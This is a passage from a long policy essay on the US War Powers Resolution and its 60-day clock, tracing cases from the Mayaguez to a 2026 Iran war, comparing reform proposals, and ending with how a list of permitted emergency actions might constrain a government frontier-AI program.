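The House overrode the veto with 284 votes, and the override would have failed if five of those members had switched. Abzug said openly that she wanted to hasten impeachment, and by Fisher's account she was not alone. Watergate therefore probably made the difference in the House, though the veto message, the lobbying and the alert may each also have moved enough votes to change the result. Watergate does not explain why the resolution had come within two or three votes of a two-thirds majority on October 12, before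 Cox was fired. Most of that support came from members who had already voted for a time limit in July, and many of them had been working on war powers since the invasion of Cambodia.

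## What has the sixty-day clock achieved, up to the 2026 Iran war?

Presidents have mostly submitted the reports that the War Powers Resolution requires. Between 1975 and March 2017 they sent Congress 168, on actions ranging from embassy evacuations to the 2003 war with Iraq, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Only one of those reports cited section 4(a)(1), the provision on hostilities that starts the 60 days. It concerned the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces seized in May 1975. Gerald Ford sent Marines to recover the ship and its crew. By the time he reported, the fighting was over and the troops had left, so citing the section did not constrain him.

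Many of the other 167 reports described deployments without fighting, so the total overstates how often presidents avoided the clock. But it also includes the Persian Gulf conflict and the bombing of Kosovo. Presidents typically wrote that they were reporting "consistent with" the resolution, without specifying which provision they meant. This omission does not legally stop the clock, but in practice somebody has to establish that it has started.

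Congress itself has started the sixty-day clock only once. In 1983, when American Marines were stationed in Lebanon, it passed a law declaring that the clock had started on August 29. The same law let the Marines stay for 18 months, which gave Ronald Reagan a reason to sign it.

The Supreme Court had made the clock more important that June. In *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, it ruled that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president's veto. A concurrent resolution to bring troops home is such a vote, so Congress was left with joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

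Congress then created a fast route through the Senate for joint resolutions to withdraw forces. It created none in the House and left the old rules for concurrent resolutions in place, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A House member who wants to force a vote on ending a war therefore has to use a concurrent resolution, which the Court has in effect ruled out. In December 2018 the Senate passed its first joint resolution by the fast route, to end American involvement in the war in Yemen. Congress passed a similar one the next year, and Donald Trump vetoed it.

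Because the concurrent resolution was in doubt, opponents of a war had to rely more on the 60-day limit, and therefore on the undefined word "hostilities".

### Libya and the drug boats

In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a working definition of hostilities that required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". This was narrower than the House committee had intended. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, a legal analysis from May 2026, traces how later administrations used the narrower definition.

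Barack Obama reported the American air operation over Libya on March 21, 2011, so the 60 days ended on May 20. The bombing continued until October. Obama's lawyers did not claim that the limit was unconstitutional. They argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities, for four reasons:

- The mission was limited, and American forces were supporting NATO.
- Those forces faced little danger.
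- Without ground troops, the conflict was unlikely to escalate.
- The strikes were themselves limited, and drones carried out some of them.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally decides such questions within the executive branch, disagreed, but Obama followed the other view.

The argument fits badly with the history of the resolution, because its supporters most wanted to stop the 1973 bombing of Cambodia, which involved no American ground troops either. In 2011 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved language declaring that the Libyan operation, including the drone strikes, constituted hostilities. On a single day that June, the House voted down both a resolution to authorize the operation and a bill to cut off part of its funding. The 60-day limit was meant to work even when Congress could not decide, but it had no effect in Libya.

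Trump's lawyers went further over the strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. American forces began the strikes in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025, and later extended them to the eastern Pacific. In November, as the 60 days were running out, an unnamed senior official told *The Washington Post* that the resolution concerned "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews could not hit back. The strikes were still going on in May 2026.

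Just Security answers this well. Trump had reported the first strike to Congress, and only the provision on hostilities could have required a report, because the strike neither put combat-equipped troops in a foreign country nor enlarged a force already there. The same kind of strike could hardly count as hostilities in September but not in November.

Obama's lawyers treated danger to American troops as one of four considerations, but by 2025 it had become nearly the whole test for whether the clock applies. As a result, the clock is least likely to apply to operations in which no Americans die, which are also the ones a president can start and continue with the least public resistance.

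### Iran and the sixtieth day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. By early May, the war had killed thousands of people, including 13 American service members, so no lawyer could plausibly call it too small or too safe to count under the Resolution. Just Security calls it the most significant American military action without congressional approval since the Korean War.

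Trump reported to Congress on March 2, which made May 1 the sixtieth day. On April 7 he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. Shortly before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the clock could "pause or stop" during a ceasefire, as Axios reported in *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). On May 1 Trump went further, writing to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated". He did not use the 30-day extension allowed for a withdrawal.

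Trump also did not argue in the letter that the limit was unconstitutional, though he told reporters that day that he did not think it was constitutional, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*. That argument would have put him at odds with earlier administrations. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted the 60-day limit in 1980 and again, for most circumstances, in 1993.

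Presidents have long claimed that a pause in fighting ends the sixty-day count. During the Tanker War of 1987 and 1988, Reagan's administration treated each clash with Iran in the Persian Gulf as a separate event, sometimes telling Congress that it "considered the matter closed". Joe Biden's administration did the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. The lawyer Brian Finucane calls this "salami slicing", because it cuts one conflict into pieces that are each shorter than 60 days.

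Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* why Iran was a harder case. Earlier presidents had mostly used the argument for incidents they could present as unconnected, with no further fighting expected, but Trump was threatening to resume the war at any moment. The resolution also applies when hostilities are clearly imminent, so a lull in the shooting does not by itself take forces outside it.

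The United States had not stopped using force, either. It had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13. In the *Prize Cases*, the Supreme Court had treated Lincoln's proclamation of a blockade as conclusive evidence of a state of war. On April 19 a Navy destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship, and Marines seized it. On May 4, three days after the letter, American forces began an operation to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and destroyed six Iranian speedboats. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. On May 7 the United States bombed a port and a coastal city in Iran. An American official told Axios that the strikes did not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

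If these were separate conflicts, as Hegseth suggested of the shipping operation, the administration should have reported each one within 48 hours. Congress tightened the reporting duty in 2023, requiring a report after any unauthorized incident in which American forces take part in an attack or hostilities, whether offensively or defensively. Anderson found no public sign of a new report by May 8. The administration was treating the later fighting as separate enough that the original sixty-day clock did not apply, but too minor to start a new one.

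The White House's argument was partly reasonable, because the large-scale bombing had stopped and some ceasefires do end wars. The resolution does not define how long a pause must last before a later battle counts as a new introduction of forces. But it is hard to call this pause peace, because it included a blockade.

On June 3, federal watchdogs began a review that the law requires once a conflict has lasted more than 60 days, even though officials still maintained that the hostilities were over (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*).

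### Six votes on ending the war

Both chambers voted repeatedly on withdrawing from the war. The table gives the House and Senate votes on the three concurrent resolutions that the House passed.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Resolution | For–against | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 3 | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | 215–208 | 4 |
| June 23 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 86 | 50–48 | 4 |
| July 23 | House | H.Con.Res. 89 | 214–208 | 4 |
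| September 15 | House | H.Con.Res. 93 | 220–204 | 7 |
| September 24 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 89 | 49–50 | 4 |
| November 19 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 93 | 48–51 | 3 |

House Republican leaders had called off the first vote on May 21, when absences put them at risk of losing. Iran Herald's *Trump faces jolt as US House passes resolution* quotes Speaker Mike Johnson's objection that the measure would weaken the American position in peace talks. Nixon had made the same argument about Cambodia in 1973.

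A White House official told ABC News that the Senate's June 23 vote to adopt the resolution had "no significance" (*Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). The official said that there were no hostilities to withdraw from and that Republican absences had produced the result. Two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, did not vote, and the resolution would have failed on a tie if both had voted no. The Associated Press's *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reports that Republican senators reversed course the next day, after Trump berated them at a closed-door lunch.

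Trump did not withdraw the forces. On June 17 he had signed a memorandum with Iran to preserve the ceasefire, but on July 7, after attacks on commercial ships, he ordered new strikes. He notified Congress in a letter dated July 10. The Straits Times reported in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) that his administration saw this as opening a second 60-day period.

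At a hearing that month, Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, told Hegseth that this theory would let a president declare a temporary ceasefire and stop the clock "just at the moment that it becomes legally inconvenient". According to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026), Hegseth replied that the president had all the authority he needed under Article II of the Constitution. On that view, the sixty-day count is irrelevant because the president never needs approval.

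Even by the administration's count, the second period ended around September 8. A week later the House voted for withdrawal by its widest margin yet, while the two sides were still exchanging occasional missile strikes. The Senate rejected withdrawal twice, in September and in November. In September Thom Tillis of North Carolina and three other Republicans voted in favor, but one Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, voted against. Tillis voted no in November. *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (IANS, 2026) reports that the November vote was the Senate's fifteenth attempt to end the war, by the count of Senator Adam Schiff's office. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin told the Senate that 23 Americans had died and that the war had cost at least $47 billion.

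The House's strongest vote to end the war, 220 to 204, was 63 votes short of two-thirds, so opponents could not have overridden a veto at any point in 2026. Under the 1973 text they should not have needed to, because neither chamber had voted to authorize the war. Trump continued the war after majorities in both chambers had voted to end it, although Clement Zablocki had promised the House that with a time limit, a president would need a majority in both chambers to continue a war.

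John Hart Ely's explanation for presidential wars, that Congress prefers not to vote, does not fit this case very well. Members repeatedly voted on the record, but they had no way to make the sixty-day limit take effect once the president denied that the clock was running.

### Courts and money

Judges have dismissed the earlier lawsuits over the sixty-day deadline without deciding whether the president broke the law. Anderson describes two obstacles to these suits. Some judges treat war powers as a political question for Congress and the president to resolve, at least until the two reach a clear impasse. Plaintiffs must also show a specific personal injury, which individual members of Congress generally cannot do when the injury is to Congress as a whole.

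The first obstacle may be smaller since *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that it is for judges to decide whether the executive has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. On the second, Anderson thinks a majority of either chamber might be able to sue together. He thinks soldiers ordered to fight might also be able to sue, as courts allowed during the Vietnam War. In May he wrote that a majority against the war seemed out of reach. Six weeks later, majorities in both chambers had voted against it, but the Senate's later votes would make an impasse harder to prove.

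Congress can also end a military campaign by refusing to fund it, as it did with the bombing of Cambodia. In 2026, however, approving funds could have helped Trump's legal case as well as his campaign. The administration asked for $87.6 billion in supplemental funding. Murkowski wanted to know whether approving it would count as authorizing the war, and Hegseth said he would ask the Pentagon's lawyers. She had in mind a precedent from the 1999 bombing of Kosovo, when Bill Clinton's Justice Department concluded that a supplemental appropriation could satisfy the War Powers Resolution without separate language authorizing the war, although Section 8(a) was supposed to rule this out.

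Opponents of the war have more leverage over new funding than over a withdrawal resolution, because a supplemental spending bill ordinarily needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president cannot veto a refusal to pass one. In November two House Democrats, Ro Khanna and Yassamin Ansari, said they would vote against any government funding that did not forbid offensive operations in Iran. Federal funding runs out on December 11, and Democrats take control of Congress in January after winning the midterm elections. As in 1973, a budget deadline may do more to limit the war than the other methods.

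### Does the clock work unseen?

Lists of violations leave out wars that a president kept short, or never started, because of the deadline. The political scientists David Auerswald and Peter Cowhey argued in *Ballotbox Diplomacy* (1997) that the resolution had changed how presidents use force and that conflicts had become shorter since it passed.

It is hard to credit the law with that change. Conscription also ended in 1973, and the memory of Vietnam would have made presidents wary of long wars under any statute. The earlier period includes Korea and Vietnam, and two wars of that length can dominate an average. The study also dates from 1997, so it does not cover Kosovo, Libya, the boat strikes or Iran, where presidents continued past the sixtieth day or argued that they had never reached it.

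The question is hard to answer even for the Iran war alone. Trump ordered the ceasefire 38 days after the first strikes and 24 days before the deadline, as one would expect if he wanted to finish in time. But he may have been following his own timetable. According to a Democratic aide quoted in The Straits Times, he had said at the outset that the war would last four to six weeks, and the ceasefire came in the sixth.

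Anderson makes a more modest case for the clock, arguing that presidents stretch the resolution's wording but also adjust the pace and scope of operations to make their reading sound plausible. Hegseth took care to describe the shipping operation in May as temporary, defensive and distinct from the earlier bombing. Trump suspended it after two days, though reportedly because diplomats had asked him to. A president who thought the resolution was meaningless would not need to adjust or justify operations in this way. Still, most of the evidence concerns how officials described operations, and there is much weaker evidence that they would have fought differently without the law.

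Supporters also credit the resolution with making members of Congress take a position. Just Security calls it "an invaluable instrument" for forcing debate, despite its faults. The resolution does force debate, but mostly through provisions other than the clock. Members can force a vote on withdrawal as easily on the fifth day of a war as on the sixty-fifth. The clock has its own fast procedures for votes on authorizing a war, but Congress has never fully used them. When it did pass authorizations, it usually used other procedures and acted sooner than the deadlines required.

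The 60-day deadline mattered to some Republicans in the spring of 2026. They had helped to defeat every attempt to stop the war, but Jimison reported in *A 60-day deadline could pressure Trump to end the Iran war* that several indicated they would expect Trump to wind it down or seek approval after 60 days. By the end of April, according to CBS News, some were working on a bill to authorize the use of force. Susan Collins of Maine voted with the Democrats. This is the best recent evidence for the clock, because the approaching deadline was pushing members of the president's own party toward a vote on authorizing the war, which Congress had never held.

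Trump's letter of May 1 relieved that pressure. If the hostilities were over, Republicans had nothing to authorize and no need to oppose their president. Axios reported within a week that lawmakers were reassessing their plans and that it was unclear whether a vote would, or even could, happen.

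## Would the Senate's list have constrained presidents better?

Barack Obama and Donald Trump both continued military operations past the sixtieth day by arguing that the fighting had changed since it began. That argument would have helped them little under section 3 of the Javits bill, which applied from the moment American forces went into combat. A president would have needed an actual or imminent attack on the United States or its forces, Americans to evacuate, or a law that specifically authorized the fighting.

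The table compares five operations with those clauses, using the reasons each administration gave in public. This is slightly unfair to the presidents, who would have chosen their words more carefully if the list had been law.

| Operation | Official reason | Closest clause | Legal on the first day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mayaguez*, 1975 | To rescue the crew and retake the ship | Rescue of Americans | Mostly yes |
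| Grenada, 1983 | To evacuate Americans and restore order | Rescue of Americans | The evacuation only |
| Libya, 2011 | To protect civilians and support the United Nations | None | No |
| Boat strikes, 2025 | To defend the country against drug cartels | Attack on the United States | No, unless smuggling is an armed attack |
| Iran, 2026 | To remove imminent threats | Attack on American forces abroad | Probably not |

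### Five operations under section 3

The third clause fits the *Mayaguez* fairly well, because the Americans in danger were at sea and the Cambodian government was itself the threat. But Gerald Ford's report to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, gave the aims as rescuing the crew and retaking the ship. The Senate had removed the protection of property from the list, so the ship alone would not have justified force. American planes also bombed targets on the Cambodian mainland, which Ford could have defended only as protection for the crew or the Marines. A strict lawyer might have objected to parts of the operation, but the list would not have stopped it.

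The Grenada operation began in a similar way but went much further. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan reported that troops were landing to protect and evacuate Americans, and to help neighboring Caribbean states restore law and order. The third clause covered the evacuation but not the restoration of order, because the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had ruled out any aim "beyond safe and expedient evacuation". The neighbors' request would not have authorized the second purpose either, since the bill did not accept even America's own treaties as authority to fight. But a rescue and an invasion can look alike on the first day. Reagan's report disclosed the second purpose, and under a binding list he would have had good reason to leave it out.

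No clause on the Senate's list would have covered the Libya operation. Nobody had attacked the United States, and the operation was not an evacuation. The Justice Department relied on the national interest in a stable region and a credible United Nations. It also argued that the fighting would be too limited to count as war under the Constitution. Waxman (2024), in *War Powers Reform*, describes this as the usual position of recent administrations, which look at the expected "nature, scope, and duration" of an operation. Section 3 would have required a vote however small the war. The UN Security Council had voted two days before the bombing began, which makes it harder to argue that Congress had no time to vote.

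In the fall of 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, whose actions amounted to an armed attack. That would bring the boat strikes under the first clause only if "armed attack" were read very broadly. The Senate committee had written about bombs landing on American soil, and a boat carrying cocaine is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The administration could also have argued that Section 3 did not apply, because it covered only forces that had entered hostilities or were about to, and the Javits bill did not define "hostilities" either. A lawyer who thinks that strikes from a safe distance are not hostilities can say so on the first day as easily as on the sixtieth. The administration more or less maintained that the country was under armed attack but not in hostilities, though the two claims are awkward to combine.

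Trump announced the war with Iran as a defense against imminent threats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then explained that Israel was about to strike, that Iran would have responded by attacking American forces, and that hitting Iran first would reduce American casualties. His explanation is close to the wording of the second clause, which let a president forestall an imminent attack on forces abroad, but it fits the clause poorly. Alexander Bickel had accepted the power to forestall only as a reactive one, and Rubio was describing Iran's expected reaction to an ally's attack. The strikes also went far beyond protecting bases. Ruhl notes that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in them. A careful judge would probably have found the war illegal under the list. But a member of Congress who wanted to support the president could have argued that it was legal, based on intelligence that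 most of Congress had not seen, as with Cambodia in 1970.

### Would presidents have obeyed it?

On a fair reading, the list would have made most of the Grenada operation and all of the last three illegal from the first day. The War Powers Resolution does not forbid any of them until the deadline. A president who continues past it is defying a statute, and Lawfare points out that a president's constitutional authority is then generally thought to be at its "lowest ebb". Under the Javits bill, a president who went outside the list would have been in that position at once.

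The difference matters most for short wars, because the 60-day limit does not affect them. Glennon (1995) argues in *Too Far Apart* that presidents were comfortable assuming the hostilities would last less than 60 days when they ordered the invasions of Grenada, Panama and Haiti.

But Ford's conduct in the spring of 1975 suggests that a president may ignore a binding prohibition too. Congress had repeatedly banned spending on combat in and around Indochina, and by Glennon's count the military operations during the evacuation of South Vietnam conflicted with seven of these bans. On April 10 Ford asked Congress to clarify that he could use troops to bring out Americans and some Vietnamese. Congress had still not finished the legislation when Saigon was about to fall, so he went ahead without it. Members who had sponsored the War Powers Resolution said nothing. The bans also covered combat off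 the coast of Cambodia, where Ford sent the Marines two weeks later to recover the *Mayaguez*. Senator Frank Church, a sponsor of the resolution, said in 1977 that when a president's action is swift and successful, there is "little reason to expect the Congress to do anything but applaud".

These rescues were popular, and the same bans may have had more effect on the war itself. The United States did not resume bombing when North Vietnam's army overran the South that spring. How much the law contributed to that is unclear, since few Americans wanted to go back.

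A binding list would also have made the fourth clause, on specific statutory authorization, much more valuable to government lawyers. Waxman describes how they stretched the 2001 law against those responsible for the September 11 attacks to cover groups that did not exist in 2001. They also used the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq against agents of Iran. Trump could not have relied on the 2002 law for his war with Iran, because Congress had repealed it in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The Javits bill's strict wording might have prevented some of these broad readings, but Congress would still have had to repeal old authorizations before a president applied them to new conflicts.

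Presidents could also have used the Central Intelligence Agency, which carried out a drone strike on a Venezuelan port facility in December 2025, according to Ruhl. The Javits bill would not have covered the strike because the Senate had rejected Thomas Eagleton's amendment on civilians. The War Powers Resolution does not cover it either.

### Restore the list, repair the clock or repeal the law

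Eagleton never accepted the compromise of 1973. In 1977 he proposed going back to the Senate's text, and others have proposed it several times since, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change would remove any suggestion that a president has 60 to 90 days to fight without permission. Opponents repeated Jonathan Bingham's objection that a list would permit too much in some cases and too little in others.

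Glennon, a former legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted much the same remedy. He would have lengthened the list in section 2(c) and made it binding, preferably with mandatory funding cut-offs. He also wanted a definition of hostilities and enforcement by the courts. But he did not believe Congress would ever pass such a law. He argued that the Resolution had come out of a brief period of anger at Nixon, and that Congress lost the will to enforce it when the anger passed. He called it "a monument to the ignorability of a law disliked" and compared it to the old 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. If Congress would not strengthen the law, he wanted it repealed, except for the rule in section 8 that authorization must be explicit.

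Louis Fisher and David Gray Adler had a more basic objection. In *The War Powers Resolution: Time to Say Goodbye* (1998), which The Wilson Quarterly's *Declaring War* summarizes, they argued that the law "unconstitutionally delegates the power to make war to the president" and that Congress should repeal it rather than try to improve it. They thought a president should act first in a real emergency, then go to Congress, plead necessity and ask for approval. If the action had not been necessary, Congress could impeach the president. Firmage, in *The War Power of Congress and Revision of the War Powers Resolution*, had made a similar complaint about the 60-day period but still thought the law worth revising.

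The complaint about delegation is legally wrong, because section 8(d) says the Resolution gives a president no new authority. But Fisher and Adler were partly right about its effect in practice. In 1994 Walter Dellinger, a senior Justice Department lawyer, defended sending troops to Haiti partly by arguing that the Resolution "recognizes and presupposes" a president's power to act alone. Glennon thought this plainly misread the Resolution, and he knew of no earlier administration that had made the argument.

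Their alternative is less convincing. Harry Truman fought in Korea without a War Powers Resolution to use as cover, and he never went to Congress afterward to plead necessity. If a president does not ask, or Congress does not answer, the war continues. Impeachment is also a weak threat, since removing a president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

On June 7, 1995, the House voted 217 to 201 against repealing most of the law. Forty-four Republicans voted to keep the law. Speaker Newt Gingrich explained that some of them did not want to strengthen Bill Clinton's position on Bosnia. These members evidently thought repeal would look like permission, whatever its scholarly supporters intended. The idea came back during the Iran war, when the Cato Institute (2026) urged Congress to repeal the Resolution and start again.

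Fisher and Glennon later served on a committee that tried to write a replacement for the resolution. The Constitution Project's *Deciding to Use Force Abroad* (2005) recommended a law that would set no general time limit and would require advance approval except for a few defensive purposes. A president could respond to an attack on the country or its forces, forestall a reasonably imminent one, and rescue Americans abroad. These exceptions are close to the Javits list, but the committee would also have let a president meet "urgent and severe threats to the United States" if there was no time to ask Congress. An exception that broad could cover a great deal. J. William Fulbright had proposed a similar exception to the Senate in 1972. Harold Koh, another member of the committee, presented Obama's argument about Libya to the Senate in 2011 as the State Department's legal adviser. The Libya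 operation does not obviously fit any of the committee's exceptions.

John Hart Ely wanted to keep the 60-day limit and make it enforceable. *Suppose Congress Wanted a War Powers Act That Worked* (1988) concentrates on what starts the 60 days, because presidents had learned not to file the report that would do so. Ely proposed letting courts decide whether hostilities had begun. A judge would rule only on whether the 60 days should be running, not on whether the war was wise or constitutional, and Congress would then have to decide whether to approve the war. This limited role for courts would have helped in the Tanker War. Libya would have required more of a court, because the parties agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what "hostilities" meant.

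The same year, Senators Robert Byrd, Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed nearly the reverse of Ely's plan. They would have dropped the 60-day limit and given Congress a fast vote on a joint resolution instead. Glennon thought their bill would "gut" the law.

### A clock needs a definition

In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders (a Democrat, a Republican and an independent) introduced the National Security Powers Act, which Waxman cites as one of the more ambitious reforms. The bill, which did not become law, would have shortened the 60-day limit to 20 days and cut off money automatically if Congress had not approved the operation by then. It also defined hostilities to include lethal or potentially lethal force, even when American forces used it remotely or only intermittently.

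The definition was arguably more important than the length of the time limit, because a shorter limit does not constrain a president who says that the period has not started. With a limit of 20 days and no definition, Trump's lawyers would have needed the same argument about the boat strikes, but in September 2025 instead of November. The bill's wording would have countered that argument and the one about drones over Libya. It would also have made it harder to treat a string of clashes as separate events, as Reagan did in the Persian Gulf. It is less clear that the wording would have settled how long a ceasefire must last before a conflict is over, the gap Trump used in May 2026.

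Nothing happens under the 1973 law when a president ignores the deadline, another weakness that the automatic funding cut-off addressed. Officials may not legally spend money that Congress has withheld, so those who approve payments would have had their own reasons to refuse. The Congressional Research Service records the objection that Congress would always be reluctant to take money from troops already abroad. This is a good objection to a cut-off that Congress must vote for, but with an automatic one, reluctant members would have to vote to restore the money, and they might well do so. Someone would still have to establish that hostilities had begun before the money could stop, so the cut-off depended on the definition of hostilities as much as the time limit did.

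Waxman, writing in March 2024, doubts that such reforms would change as much as their supporters expect. He thinks Congress already restrains presidents politically and would do better to improve its hearings, committees and oversight of military strategy. The later Iran war weakens his case, because majorities in both chambers voted to end it and Trump continued it anyway. It does not refute him, since fear of Congress may have kept the war smaller, but it does show a political check failing in just the situation where a legal one would have been useful.

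Ruhl, writing during the Iran war, wants Congress to adopt the broad meaning of "hostilities" that the House committee intended in 1973, along with Eagleton's wording on civilians. He also wants the law to state that offensive uses of force are unauthorized until Congress approves them by statute. That would restore the central requirement of the Javits bill without its list of emergencies, though presidents' lawyers would presumably then dispute which uses of force count as "offensive".

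### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone acts. With a *standard*, such as a ban on driving too fast, someone decides afterward what was too fast. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth writing for situations that come up often.

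The clock and the list each combine a rule with a standard. The 60-day limit is a rule, and the lawyers in these disputes have hardly ever argued about the number, but the count begins with "hostilities", which is a standard. The Javits list included a rule, because Congress either has or has not passed a law authorizing a war, and a standard, "direct and imminent threat".

Parts of the list were well suited to a rule. The State Department compiled 137 occasions on which presidents had supposedly used force abroad on their own authority. Firmage reports that 69 were landings to protect American citizens and eight were actions against pirates. The Senate therefore had plenty of experience to draw on in writing a rescue clause. Large wars are rarer and less alike, so drafters have much less experience to work from.

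If a time limit lets a president respond to anything for 60 days, drafters don't have to predict what the emergencies will be. The shorter the period, the more they have to foresee. Without one, they have to list every emergency that cannot wait for a vote, but they will miss some. In December 1989 George H. W. Bush sent air patrols to help the Philippine government restore order and to protect Americans there. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told Congress that the decision had come so late at night that consultation "was simply not an option". Section 3 would have let Bush evacuate the Americans but not provide air cover for a friendly government. It allowed evacuations only of American citizens and nationals, so Ford could not have used it to rescue South Vietnamese from Saigon.

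A list can also permit too much. Glennon gives the example of an American journalist whom the Soviet Union jailed in Moscow. Suppose commandos could have freed the journalist quickly with hardly any loss of life. A list might allow such a small rescue, but most people would think that a president should not attack the Soviet Union without asking Congress. Glennon's answer is that the response must be proportionate and the emergency real, which are sensible standards if there is somebody to apply them.

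In Kaplow's example, a judge decides whether the driver was going too fast. Courts seldom decide war powers cases, so the president's own lawyers interpret the standard. According to *Policy Roundtable The War Powers Resolution*, the executive branch's test of whether an operation serves the "national interest" has become so broad that it imposes few meaningful limits. Fisher warned that officials could read the Senate bill's language on retaliation and imminent threats just as broadly, and the official reasons for the boat strikes and the Iran war suggest he was right.

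Rules are useful even if no judge enforces them, because other people can see when a president breaks them. Any voter can find out whether Congress has authorized a war, but almost nobody outside the government can find out whether an attack was imminent. So the fourth clause was probably the strongest part of the Javits list, and the power to forestall attacks was probably the weakest.

The two kinds of mistake also have different remedies. If a list forbids something urgent, a president can ask Congress for authority, though people may die while it debates. The president can also act first, admit to breaking the law and ask for approval afterward, as Fisher and Adler recommend. Their procedure would work better alongside a strict list than in place of one, because the president would have a definite violation to explain. If a list permits a war that Congress would have refused, the fighting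 will have started before anyone can object.

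## Could a list of permitted emergency actions constrain a government AI program?

A government AI program is any development or use of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) that the executive branch directs, in its own facilities or through companies. As with a war, a president could start or expand such a program in an emergency and keep much of it secret. The program could be harder to detect than a war, which at least the enemy notices, because a model on a classified network may leave nothing for outsiders to see. A list like Javits's would name the emergencies in which the executive could act alone and require a law for everything else.

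### What the government directs today

The US government is mainly a customer for frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has also influenced which models companies release and when. On October 4 President Trump announced a coordinating task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

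The members' own agencies have the stronger powers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate.

The government had already used export controls this way. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and the order did not define which models it covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's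 request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

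A nationalized project, in which the government took over the leading companies or trained frontier models itself, remains hypothetical. Some measures taken for other purposes would also suit such a project. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, lets national security agencies develop AI internally when commercial products are unsuitable. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities. A useful list of permitted actions would have to cover both the present arrangement, in which companies build the models under pressure from officials, and a future one in which the government builds them.

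### Lists for military and intelligence use

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 with a framework for agencies that use AI in national security work. The framework was the closest thing to a federal list of forbidden AI uses, and it lasted less than two years. Its outright prohibitions included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and removing humans from the decisions that lead to a nuclear launch.

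Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the earlier one "and associated guidance", which included the framework. The privacy organization EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new text gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. The memorandum does forbid agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". But existing law already prohibited unlawful surveillance, and the executive can often authorize surveillance itself. The memorandum also called for a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so there could be further limits that the public cannot read.

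Congress did not vote on either memorandum, so the 2024 list bound agencies only until a president decided to change it. This makes it a poor test of how a statutory list would work.

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, was first issued in 2012, revised in 2023, and has lasted much longer. It did not ban autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version, reproduced in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, required senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use in the field. It exempted a few kinds, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle alone. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the review for an urgent military need.

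This is close to the Javits pattern, since the directive requires approval in general and lists the exceptions, but everyone who gives the approval works for the president. The directive's main standard is also loose. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate. The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar words into its draft of the defense bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting the requirement in law would stop a president from deleting it by memorandum, but "appropriate" would still be vague.

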